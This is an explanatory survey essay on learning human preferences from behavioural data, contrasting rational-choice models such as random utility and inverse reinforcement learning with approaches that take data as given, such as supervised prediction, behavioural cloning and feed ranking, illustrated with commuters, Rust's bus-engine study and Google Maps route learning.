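# Learning human preferences from behaviour: rational-choice models versus human data taken as given

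## Two ways to read data about people

Learning preferences from behaviour means using records of what people did to work out what they want. The records may cover trips, clicks, ratings, purchases, loan repayments or arrests. Route planners, recommender systems, household robots, banks' credit models and the risk scores that judges consult before a trial all depend on such data. The people who build these systems use the data in two different ways.

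In the choice-model approach, builders treat each record as the result of a decision in which a person with goals chose from a limited set of options. They then try to infer the goals from the choice. In the data-as-given approach, builders treat the record as a fixed quantity, much as an engineer treats a temperature reading, and use it directly in the score that the system maximises or the prediction that it makes.

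Suppose two commuters each take the bus on 90 working days out of 100. One owns a car and drives on the other ten days. The other has no car, and her only alternative is a long walk. Their ticket data look the same. But the car owner chose the bus over driving 90 times, which is fair evidence that he likes the bus. The other commuter chose it over walking, as most people would, so her tickets don't show whether she would rather drive. A company that uses ticket counts to measure satisfaction will conclude that the two are equally satisfied.

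### Preferences, constraints and choice sets

A preference is a ranking of options. The car owner prefers the bus to the car if he takes the bus when both are available. Economists usually require such a ranking to meet two conditions, which Bierlaire's *Choice theory* sets out for students of transport. The ranking must cover every pair of options, and it must be transitive, so someone who ranks the bus above the car and the car above walking also ranks the bus above walking.

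A utility function turns the ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a course text on travel modelling, explains that only the differences between the numbers matter. A commuter who scores the bus at 5 and the car at 3 behaves exactly like one who scores them at 105 and 103.

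Constraints are whatever rules out options, such as money, time, law, distance or other people's decisions. The options that remain form the choice set. Bierlaire gives the example of a traveller who has to go 12 kilometres, where the ways of travelling are car, bus, metro and walking. She has no driving licence and 12 kilometres is too far to walk, so her choice set is bus and metro. An option that costs more than her income is also excluded, so its absence from her records doesn't show that she dislikes it.

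The dispute also involves the terms "exogenous" and "endogenous". An exogenous quantity comes from outside the model and is unaffected by what the system does, while an endogenous one arises inside the model and can change when the system changes. For a bus company setting fares, the weather is exogenous. The number of rides is endogenous if passengers respond to the price, though the company may well plan as if it were exogenous.

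### Working back from the choice

Write C for the choice set, i for an option in it, and θ (theta) for the unknown numbers that describe a person's tastes. The choice-model approach then rests on one assumption:

observed choice = the option i in C with the highest U(i; θ) + noise

The analyst sees the choice, knows or guesses C, and looks for the θ that best accounts for what the person did.

Bierlaire's simplest case shows how a choice can give information about θ. Suppose the only unknown is the value a traveller puts on an hour of her time. Say the bus costs 2 euros, the car costs 6, and the car saves 20 minutes. If she drives, she pays 4 euros more to save a third of an hour, so an hour is worth at least 12 euros to her. If she takes the bus, it is worth at most 12. Her choices at other prices and on other journeys would narrow the range.

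Real travellers drive on some days and take the bus on others even when prices and times are unchanged, so rational-choice models include a noise term. TFResource attributes the noise to several sources. The traveller may be misinformed about the options, the analyst may lack facts that the traveller knows, such as the odds of getting a seat, or the day may have been unusual, for instance because relatives were visiting. Bierlaire adds that the noise can be read either as real randomness in human behaviour or as the analyst's ignorance about people who do in fact maximise utility. The most common assumption about the noise's distribution leads to the softmax choice rule, under which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its utility.

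Robotics researchers have applied the same idea well beyond shopping and travel. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret almost anything a person does around a robot as an approximately reward-maximising choice from some set of options. If a person hits the off switch when she could have done nothing, she preferred a stopped robot to whatever it was about to do, so the robot should lower its estimate of the reward for that course of action. On this view, even a reward function that a designer writes by hand is only one more piece of evidence about what the designer wanted. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody shows the person an explicit menu, the designer has to guess the choice set, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong reward. An analyst who assumed that both commuters had cars would make this error.

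*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) compares interpreting behavioural data to interpreting sonar. A submarine commander has a list of times at which sound waves returned, which are useless until a model from physics turns them into distances. The paper argues that behavioural data are closer to sonar pings than to video, although the data look as if anyone could read them directly.

### Putting the record into the objective

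In the data-as-given approach the record, x, appears in a different place:

system's action = the action a with the highest W(a; x)

Here W is the objective of the system or its owner, and x is a constant. The formula has no term for what the person was trying to achieve or what else she could have done. In practice x takes three forms, which raise different problems.

A platform can count a click or a rating as value in itself. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) calls such a platform an "engagement learner" and defines its utility as the total of all the ratings its users report, where a "rating" may stand for watch time, views, likes or comments. The platform's utility therefore rises if a group of users agree to give positive ratings to items they would honestly have rated zero. Platforms usually defend relying on clicks by saying that people click on what they want. *Functional Misalignment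 in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls that assumption imperfect, because high-volume signals mostly capture quick reactions and few considered judgements. Kleinberg et al. imagine a "smart" pantry that is meant to learn its owner's preferences but learns only what she will eat, so it keeps ordering larger bags of crisps for someone who had been trying to keep small ones.

The constant can also be a fact about a person, or about the group she belongs to, inside somebody else's utility function. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, work through the case of a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. Let r(x) be the probability that a defendant with characteristics x would commit a violent crime if released. Set the value of release at zero. The expected value of detention is then

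r(x) × (value of preventing a crime) − (cost of detention)

and the judge should detain when r(x) is at least the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs, the threshold is 50%. Lending works the same way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) writes the decision-maker's gain from saying yes to person i as αp + β(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the good outcome, α the gain if it happens and β the (usually negative) gain if it does not. A bank that earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default should lend only when p exceeds 90%. Should the bank look at nothing except the applicant's neighbourhood, then p is just the neighbourhood's repayment rate, and a base rate has become a fact about a person.

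In these formulas, the judge or the bank maximises utility, and the defendant or the borrower only contributes a number. The maximisation can make the formulas look like choice models, but they don't model how the defendant or the borrower chooses. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, list the assumptions hidden by this approach: that progress towards the goal can be expressed as a single utility that depends only on decisions and outcomes, that refusing a loan does the same harm to everyone who would have repaid it, and that all the decisions can be evaluated in a single batch, without asking whether people will change their behaviour once they see how the system decides.

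Finally, the constant can be a reward function that somebody learned from human choices and then froze. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes the usual sequence. A person sees two stretches of an agent's behaviour and picks one. An algorithm turns many such picks into a reward function, and the agent then serves the person by maximizing the expected reward. The learning step belongs to the choice-model approach, since it needs an account of how people choose. After that, the reward is taken as given, like the click count. Jeon and colleagues' robot instead keeps a range of possible rewards and revises its estimate whenever someone pushes it away or switches it off. So one system can use both approaches, moving from the first to the second when it stops inferring preferences.

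### Copying is a separate thing

Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, is a third use of behavioural data that belongs to neither approach. An algorithm learns from pairs of situations and actions to do what people did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it sharply from inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer the reward function behind a sequence of actions. Imitation learning does not require the assumption that the actions were good. Economists similarly distinguish structural models, which describe the preferences, beliefs and constraints behind behaviour, from reduced-form models, which only summarise the behaviour.

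An imitator would give both commuters a 90% probability of taking the bus, and it would be right about both as long as nothing changed. It would also reproduce any mistakes in the data. Kleinberg et al. give the example of software that learns from radiologists' past diagnoses. Such software predicts what a radiologist would say about an X-ray, including what a tired radiologist would say. The paper cites research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start.

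It is easy to move from imitating people to taking their data as given. A program that predicts clicks is a kind of imitator, but once a platform ranks posts by the predicted clicks, it treats those predictions as a fixed part of its objective.

### Each side holds something fixed

Both approaches make an assumption about what is exogenous. The data-as-given approach treats people's behaviour as fixed, while the choice-model approach treats their preferences as fixed and lets their behaviour vary.

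In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) observe that most research on fair algorithms assumes that the rule for punishing people has no effect on how many commit crimes. In their own model, each person compares the net benefit of a crime, allowing for the chance of conviction, with an outside option such as a legal job. Changing the conviction rule changes that comparison and therefore the crime rate, so which fairness criterion fits the goal of reducing crime depends on how people respond. To explain the crime rate this way, the model takes as given the distributions of benefits, penalties as people feel them, and outside options. These distributions can differ between groups, and Jung and colleagues do not try to explain why.

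Suppose the bus company doubles its fares. A planner who treats behaviour as fixed forecasts revenue by multiplying each commuter's 90 rides by the new fare. A planner who treats preferences as fixed expects the car owner to drive more and the woman whose only alternative is walking to keep paying, at least for a while. The second forecast is surely better over the next few months. It is less secure over ten years, since the woman may buy a car and the car owner may come to dislike buses. Treating behaviour as fixed is a reasonable shortcut when the system leaves people's options and incentives alone, but a poor one when the system is meant to change them.

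### A dispute spread over several fields

No single text started this argument, and people on different sides have often not read each other's work. The economist Daniel McFadden brought random utility models into the study of choice in the 1970s. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in a 2000 paper. Rawat and Rust find that the two traditions began independently and converged on much the same mathematics. Their terms differ, so *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes a short glossary for choice modellers. For example, an "alternative" in their field is an "output class" in machine learning, and the multinomial logit function is the softmax function.

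The disagreement also differs between fields. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues describe it as one between theory-driven modellers, who start from an account of how people decide, and data-driven modellers, who regard the process behind the data as partly unknowable and judge a model by its predictions on new cases. Kleinberg et al. describe a clash between a psychology culture and a machine-learning culture. Neither division matches the one used here. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, is a machine-learning method that is also a choice model.

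The closest comparison is in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), which contrasts AI safety, which tries to keep capable systems in line with human intentions, with fair machine learning, which tries to stop automated decisions from treating groups unjustly. According to the paper, AI safety researchers avoid specifying what people value and try to model it by observing how people behave. Fair machine learning researchers translate criteria that institutions already use, such as those for credit scoring or school admissions, into algorithms. They mostly use supervised learning, in which the features of the domain cannot change, so the model represents the domain at a single point in time. A companion paper, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), attributes the difference to the fields' histories. AI safety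 grew out of fears of human extinction and borrowed from game theory, with its rational agents. Fair machine learning grew out of concern about biased classifiers and gained force from an investigation of risk scores in pretrial detention by the news organisation ProPublica.

This sketch of two research cultures has exceptions in both directions. Jung and colleagues work on fairness but model people as rational agents who respond to incentives. In much work on AI alignment, researchers learn a reward from human comparisons and then maximise it as a fixed target.

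## How a choice model turns behaviour into preferences

The choice-model approach began in economics as a rule for interpreting purchases. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists stop asking how much satisfaction consumers feel and look only at what they buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. This idea, called revealed preference, can be tested, because if she later buys the second basket when she could still afford the first, no fixed ranking explains both purchases.

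By Samuelson's rule, the car-owning commuter contradicts himself, since he sometimes takes the bus and sometimes drives when both are available. An economist who applied the rule strictly could conclude only that the commuter has no stable ranking, and would throw away the information in the 90 to 10 split.

### Random utility

In *Economic Choices* (McFadden, 2000), his Nobel lecture, Daniel McFadden recalls that before the 1960s, economists who applied their theory to data mostly used totals for whole markets and treated each market as one representative consumer. A single average consumer is not much use to a transport planner, because each commuter either takes the bus or doesn't. In Access Magazine, McFadden describes the alternative he developed. People's tastes vary, and the costs of the options set a tipping point in the range of tastes at which people switch from one option to another.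 When the bus fare goes up, the tipping point moves, and a model can predict how much the share of people on the bus will fall.

A random utility model represents the noise as a random shock, ε(i) (epsilon), with a specified distribution. The person chooses the option with the highest U(i) + ε(i), where ε(i) stands for whatever she knew that day and the analyst did not, such as rain or a heavy bag. The analyst can therefore work out only the probability that she chooses each option.

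That probability depends on how the shocks are distributed. McFadden's model uses the type 1 extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that a shock is below e equals exp(−exp(−e)). It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The softmax choice rule follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose option i receives the shock e. It beats option j if j's shock is below e + U(i) − U(j), which happens with probability exp(−exp(−e) × exp(U(j) − U(i))).
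2. If the shocks are independent, the probability that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms, so the exponents add up.
3. The shock e can take any value, so the analyst averages over its distribution. Writing t for exp(−e), the average is the integral of exp(−tS) over all positive t, where S is the sum of exp(U(j) − U(i)) over every option, including i itself. That integral equals 1/S.

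Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(U(i)) gives the softmax rule:

P(i) = exp(U(i)) / Σ exp(U(j))

If the shocks are larger or smaller than the standard size, the analyst divides every U by a scale σ (sigma). The person nearly always takes the best option when σ is close to zero, and she comes closer to choosing at random as σ grows.

Researchers assume the Gumbel distribution mostly for convenience, and no psychological finding singles it out. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and point out that other natural candidates, such as the normal distribution, give no such formula and require a lot of computation.

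### The two commuters

With two options, the softmax rule says that the difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds. The car owner takes the bus nine times as often as he drives, so with σ set to 1

U(bus) − U(car) = ln 9 = 2.20

With only a hundred days of data, the 95% confidence interval for this number runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. For the second commuter, the same arithmetic gives U(bus) − U(walk) = 2.20. It gives no value for a car, and collecting more days of tickets would not change that.

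Suppose a car-share scheme now opens on her street. To forecast what she will do, an analyst needs a value for the car from somewhere else, usually from weights on time and cost estimated from other people's choices. Say those data put a car 3 above walking. Setting walking at zero gives:

| Option | U | exp(U) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 1 | 10% | 3% |
| Bus | 2.20 | 9 | 90% | 30% |
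| Car-share | 3 | 20.1 | not available | 67% |

With the car-share available, a woman who took the bus nine days in ten would take it three days in ten. A forecast that extended her ticket history would still predict nine. But the 67% depends heavily on the borrowed number. If a car were only 2 above walking, the car-share would get 42% of her trips, and at 4 it would get 85%. If the analyst assumed that she ranks the bus above a car by as much as the car owner does, the car would be level with walking and would get 9%. The analyst can use the choice model to see that her value for a car is missing, but has to get that value from people who had the option of using one.

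### Red buses and blue buses

The forecast also relies on the shocks being independent. Under the softmax rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two options, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Before the car-share opened, the second commuter took the bus nine times as often as she walked, and the model predicts that she will still do so afterwards (30% to 3%).

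The standard objection to it uses an example in which the bus company repaints half its red buses blue and the car owner doesn't care about the colour. An analyst who lists the blue bus as a separate option gives it the same utility as the red one. The weights are now 9 for red, 9 for blue and 1 for the car, so the predicted share of car trips falls from 10% to about 5%. The share should stay at 10%, because the new colour gives nobody a reason to stop driving. The error arises because the model gives the blue bus an independent shock, when in fact anything that makes the red bus unattractive on a given morning, such as a long wait in the rain, makes the blue one unattractive too.

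The same problem arises in more realistic cases. If the second commuter walks on sunny mornings because she wants the exercise, the car-share will replace few of those walks, and the model will overstate its effect on walking. Economists have developed models that relax the assumption. The nested logit model puts similar options into groups that share part of their shock, and the mixed logit model lets tastes vary from person to person. Both need more data, and for the nested logit the analyst has to decide which options are similar.

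### Choices with consequences

The choices considered so far do not affect later options, but many decisions do. For example, a commuter who buys an annual pass today makes every later bus trip cheaper. The usual framework for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a) for taking an action in a state, the probability p(s′|s, a) that the next state will be s′, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's rewards relative to this period's.

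Let V(s) be the most that a person can expect to get, now and later, starting from state s. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of itself:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. A person who follows this equation does the same thing every time she is in the same state, and real people do not. Adding extreme-value shocks to the rewards solves the problem, as it did for single choices. The second line then becomes the soft Bellman equation, and the softmax rule applies to Q instead of U:

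V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The expression with the logarithm is the average value a person gets from picking the best option after seeing the day's shocks. For the second commuter on a single day, it is ln(1 + 9) = 2.30 before the car-share, slightly more than the 2.20 she would get by always taking the bus, because she walks on days when walking is better. With the car-share, it rises to 3.40. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that if β is zero, the terms for the future drop out and the formulas reduce to McFadden's model of a single choice.

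### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). The paper studies the decisions of one man, Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, he could keep the old engine and carry out normal maintenance, or replace it with a rebuilt one. An old engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down with passengers on board. A replacement costs thousands of dollars but sets the mileage back to zero. Rust's main estimates use ten years of records for 104 buses, a total of 8,156 monthly decisions.

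A model without shocks would have Zurcher replace every engine at the same mileage. In the records, replacements happened anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Economists often handled such mismatches by adding an error term to the finished model. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it has Zurcher randomly departing from the decisions that the theory assumes he makes optimally. He instead treated the shocks as facts that Zurcher knew and took into account but the economist did not know. For example, a driver might have reported that a bus was running smoothly, or all the service bays might have been full.

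The estimation works like this:

1. From the odometer readings, estimate how quickly buses add miles. This step needs no theory of choice.
2. Guess the unknown numbers θ, which here are the cost of a replacement and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess. The solution gives a probability of replacement at each of 90 mileage levels.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of what Zurcher actually did with each bus in each month. The result is the likelihood of the data under the guess.
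5. Adjust the guess to raise the likelihood and go back to step 3, until no further change helps.

Rust named this the nested fixed point algorithm because solving for behaviour (step 3) happens inside the search for preferences. Each round took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Rust also assumed that Zurcher expected mileage to build up at the rate it actually did, because the records don't show his expectations. Economists call this assumption rational expectations.

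The estimates are initially in units of the shocks, like the 2.20 for the commuters. Rust converted them into dollars using Zurcher's figures for the actual cost of a replacement, which averaged $9,499 for the newer buses. On that scale, Zurcher behaved as if monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on those from 1975. This difference would explain why he replaced the engines of the newer buses from 1979 about 57,600 miles sooner than those of the 1975 buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. The explanation is plausible, but Rust had no maintenance bills to check it against, so the evidence for the faster rise in costs is the early replacements themselves.

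Several cost functions fitted Rust's data about equally well but predicted different replacement rates at high mileage, where there were few buses. Rust showed the curves to Zurcher, the decision-maker, and asked which best described what he did. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at a replacement rate of 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, and Rust preferred those models partly for that reason. Few researchers doing this kind of study can ask the decision-maker. But because Zurcher's answer helped Rust choose the model, it can't also count as an independent test of it.

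Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, by comparing a model with β = 0.9999 to one with β = 0, in which he considers only the current month's costs. Rust wrote that the data "clearly reject" the short-sighted version. The p-values were 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Pooling all the buses gave a much smaller p-value, but another of Rust's tests showed that the groups were too different to pool. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (2021), Ferrall rewrote the analysis from scratch and reproduced Rust's solution of the model almost exactly. He also found small discrepancies in how the original code had sorted the mileage data, and correcting them raised the p-value for the 1975 buses from 0.053 to 0.078. The data notes for a later version of the paper, which covers all six of Rust's main tests, describe the p-values as "essentially the same" as the originals.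 The method therefore replicates well, but the evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is moderate. That evidence also depends on assuming a simple shape for the cost function. When Rust allowed any shape, the two versions fitted equally well, which is an example of a general problem discussed in a later section.

The model also assumes that, given the mileage, each month's shocks are unrelated to the previous month's. Rust found no strong evidence against this for the 1975 buses but rejected it for the newer ones (p = 0.004), perhaps because some buses were persistently better than others in ways the records don't show.

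Later economists found ways to avoid solving the model again for every guess. Rawat and Rust describe one that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. It uses the same step as the commuter calculation, in which the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their Q values. An economist can therefore measure the odds directly from the data and work backwards to the rewards. The estimates are somewhat less precise, because errors in the measured odds carry over into them.

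### The same formula from machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning started because engineers often can't write down the reward that a reinforcement learning program is trained to maximise. For example, nobody has a formula for driving well. Ng and Russell's early methods looked for a reward under which an expert's demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the engineer's list of relevant features always leaves out something the expert cared about.

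Ziebart's alternative, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, uses the average features of the demonstrated behaviour. Suppose the engineer describes routes by a few features, such as kilometres of motorway and number of left turns, and averages each over all the demonstrated trips. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same averages. To match the data while assuming as little else as possible, the method selects the pattern with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness equal to −Σ P(a) log P(a).

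The solution to this problem is the softmax rule with the soft Bellman equation, where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm finds the weights by repeated correction. If drivers average 8 kilometres of motorway per trip and the current weights predict 5, it raises the weight on motorways, solves for behaviour again and repeats the comparison. Rawat and Rust show that an economist does the same when maximising the likelihood of the observed actions, so Ziebart's procedure and Rust's are nearly the same calculation.

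Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, extend the approach to games with several players and give another argument for maximising entropy. They prove that, among all predictions consistent with their rationality condition, the one with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case error. Error here is larger when the prediction gave less probability to what people then did. They also argue for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour directly, because a full strategy can take an enormous amount of data to learn, while the goal behind it may be short to describe.

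### What the noise means

The two fields agree on the formula and disagree about where the randomness comes from. In the econometric version, the person maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) + ε(a)

She always takes the best action, and she looks random only because the observer can't see ε. In the maximum-entropy version, she maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) + σ × (entropy of her choice probabilities)

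Here there are no hidden facts, and she has a direct taste for mixing her actions. Rawat and Rust show that the two objectives lead to the same behaviour because the entropy term equals the average value of the hidden shocks attached to the actions she picks. This holds for the second commuter. The entropy of a 90/10 split is 0.33, and her average utility from the visible part is 0.9 × 2.20, or 1.98. Together they come to about 2.30, the value that the soft Bellman equation produced.

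Rawat and Rust, whose survey takes an economist's view, find the taste for randomness hard to justify, since it isn't clear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention that Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay give the same formula a different basis, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a 2007 method, treats the randomness as error in carrying out the best plan.

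None of this matters much for predicting tomorrow's trip, but it matters a great deal for deciding what would be good for the commuter. Suppose someone arranges for her to take the bus every day. If she walked on ten days because those were good days for walking, the arrangement lowers her average utility from 2.30 to 2.20. If those walks were mistakes, it raises her average from 1.98 to 2.20. Her ticket data are identical in both cases. A later section deals with choosers who make systematic mistakes.

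### Learning routes from Google Maps trips

Rust's model had 90 mileage levels. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), has about 200 million states, one for each segment of the road network. The actions are the turns from one segment to the next. Each segment has a negative reward, and the driver wants to reach the destination with the highest total reward. The researchers inferred the rewards from 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation, collected over two weeks, and used another 10 million for validation. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters because it combines a neural network, which uses general features such as travel time, distance, surface and road type, with a separate adjustment for every segment.

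Solving for behaviour across the whole network at every update would be far too slow, so the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. They also simplified the model of the driver. Maximum-entropy methods assume a driver weighs up every possible route to the destination, with some noise. The new algorithm assumes she does this only for the next few steps and takes the single best route from there. With a horizon of ten steps, the algorithm was most accurate and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, though the result would also fit other explanations.

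Inferring a weight for each road segment was more practical than copying drivers' turns. Google can compute the weights once, store them, and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm for any pair of places, including pairs that no driver in the data travelled between. A program that imitated drivers turn by turn would have to run at every step of every request.

Rawat and Rust, like the paper's abstract, report a 16 to 24% improvement in global route quality, but the detailed results are narrower. They measure the share of suggested routes that exactly match the driver's actual route, compared with a system that minimises travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain is for mopeds and scooters, for which the researchers had no worldwide data. In a test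 in nine metropolitan areas, matches for these vehicles rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The overlap between suggested and actual routes, a more forgiving measure, rose only from 69% to 72% for driving worldwide. These are still large improvements for a mature product, but half of all drivers took a route that differed somewhere from the suggestion.

Most of the gain came from the flexible reward, and little came from the theory of noise. In the nine test areas, the Bayesian, maximum-entropy and new algorithms all matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of driving routes when they used the largest reward model. The new algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple reward based on general features alone, and 49.3% when that reward also included an adjustment for each segment.

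Some of those adjustments do not reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model accounted for this by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. That produced better directions, but the reward compensated for an error about which routes were available, not a liking for that segment. The trips also came from people using navigation, so some were presumably following routes Google had suggested, and their choices partly reflect the old system. The researchers acknowledge that, even after they filter out poor-quality trips, the model will learn some rewards that don't match what users want.

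## How systems use human data as given

In the Google Maps project, a flexible reward improved the routes far more than any theory of how drivers make mistakes. An engineer might stop modelling both the mistakes and the drivers' goals, and keep whatever predicts the data best. Many systems that serve or judge people work this way, for good reasons.

### Predicting an outcome from recorded traits

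The simplest design is supervised prediction. Suppose a bank wants to know which applicants will repay a loan:

1. It collects 10,000 past loans. For each one it records the borrower's traits x, such as income, debts and years in the same job, and the outcome y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.
2. It sets 2,000 of the loans aside.
3. On the other 8,000, it fits a function f(x) that comes out close to 1 for people who repaid and close to 0 for people who defaulted. The function may be a weighted sum, a decision tree or a neural network.
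4. It compares f(x) with what happened on the 2,000 loans it set aside. If 100 of those borrowers had a predicted repayment rate of 92%, about 92 of them should have repaid.
5. It applies f(x) to new applicants.

The bank doesn't need to know why people repay. A borrower who repaid easily out of savings and one who repaid by skipping meals both enter the data as a 1. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, argues that ignoring the reasons is fine for a large class of decisions, including scoring credit and choosing which tax returns to audit, because the decision-maker needs only a forecast. He cites research in which models predicted reoffending better than judges did.

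### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is supervised prediction applied to actions. The situation, or state s, replaces the traits, and the action a replaces the outcome. The result is a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

Suppose the bus company wants an automated bus and has recordings of its drivers. Engineers cut the recordings into pairs, such as "amber light 30 metres ahead" and "braked". They then adjust the policy to make the following sum over all the pairs as small as possible:

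−Σ log π(a|s)

Suppose the drivers braked at 70 of 100 such lights and accelerated through the other 30. The average loss per light is 0.69 for a policy that brakes half the time, 0.61 for one that brakes 70% of the time and 0.76 for one that brakes 90% of the time. The 70% policy has the lowest loss because it matches the drivers. The 90% policy has the highest loss, even though it is presumably safer, because the formula doesn't include safety.

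The engineers don't have to solve a Bellman equation or guess what the drivers wanted. In her lecture slides *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, the roboticist Anca Dragan calls this treating humans as "black-box policies" and contrasts it with treating them as agents with intentions. Assuming a goal can reduce the amount of data needed, as Waugh and colleagues argued, but this matters less when data are plentiful. Language models are first trained to imitate human writers, with the text so far as the state and the next word fragment as the action.

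Cloning may not teach a system to recover from its mistakes, and ordinary tests can miss this weakness. Suppose the automated bus has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and a mistake puts it somewhere no driver ever took it, such as halfway onto the kerb. The recordings contain no examples of how to recover from there. If the bus never recovers, it will spend about 37 of its first 100 steps off course on average, and a growing share of the steps after that. A test on recordings set aside for that purpose would still show 99% accuracy, because they also contain only places the human drivers went.

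### Ranking a feed

A social media feed combines many predictions in one score. In 2023 Twitter (now X) published the formula behind its main feed. No major platform had done so before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each candidate post, the system estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways, such as liking or replying. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by total, highest first.

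NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* gives some of the weights at the time of the release. A like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author then answered for 75. A later list in Social Media Today puts the reply at 13.5, and gives 10 for clicking into a conversation and staying at least two minutes. Here is how three of the later weights would rank three invented posts for one commuter:

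| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (13.5) | Two-minute stay (10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to the new bus timetable | 10% | 1% | 15% | 1.69 |
| Angry post about bus fares | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1.24 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.52 |

The guide comes first, mostly because she is likely to spend time on it. With the original reply weight of 27, the angry post would score 2.05 and the guide 1.82, so the angry post would move to the top. The photo comes last either way, although it is the post she is most likely to like. Both rankings use the same predictions of her behaviour, and only the platform's weight for a reply differs.

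### The case for leaving goals out

The best-known defence of this approach comes from the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), whose *Statistical Modeling* divided his profession into two cultures. Statisticians in the data-modelling culture assume a mechanism that produced the data, such as a linear equation plus noise, and draw conclusions from its estimated parameters. Rust's study of bus engines would belong to this culture. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the mechanism as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it on data they held back. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought this had harmed the profession.

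Breiman's main objection was that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and apply to the world only if the world works in a similar way. The usual tests often miss a mismatch. In his seven-variable simulation, standard tests accepted a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Choice models carry the same risk. An analyst who wrongly assumes that commuters maximise utility will still get an estimate of what an hour is worth to them, with a confidence interval. This error can't arise with the bank's f(x), which doesn't assume rationality.

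It can go wrong in other ways, but the bank can find out by checking its forecasts. Thirteen years as a consultant convinced Breiman that accuracy on a test set was the right measure of a model. One of his projects used a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. The tree was trained on 25,000 compounds and was right 95% of the time on another 5,000. Another project tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather measurements, with five years of data for training and two for testing. Breiman called it a failure because it gave too many false alarms in the two test years, a problem that a good fit to the first five years would not have revealed.

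Giving up on an interpretable mechanism can also make predictions much more accurate. Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests, in which many trees vote, and graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. On handwritten digits from ZIP codes, the forest cut the error rate from 17.1% to 6.2%, but on a diabetes data set only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

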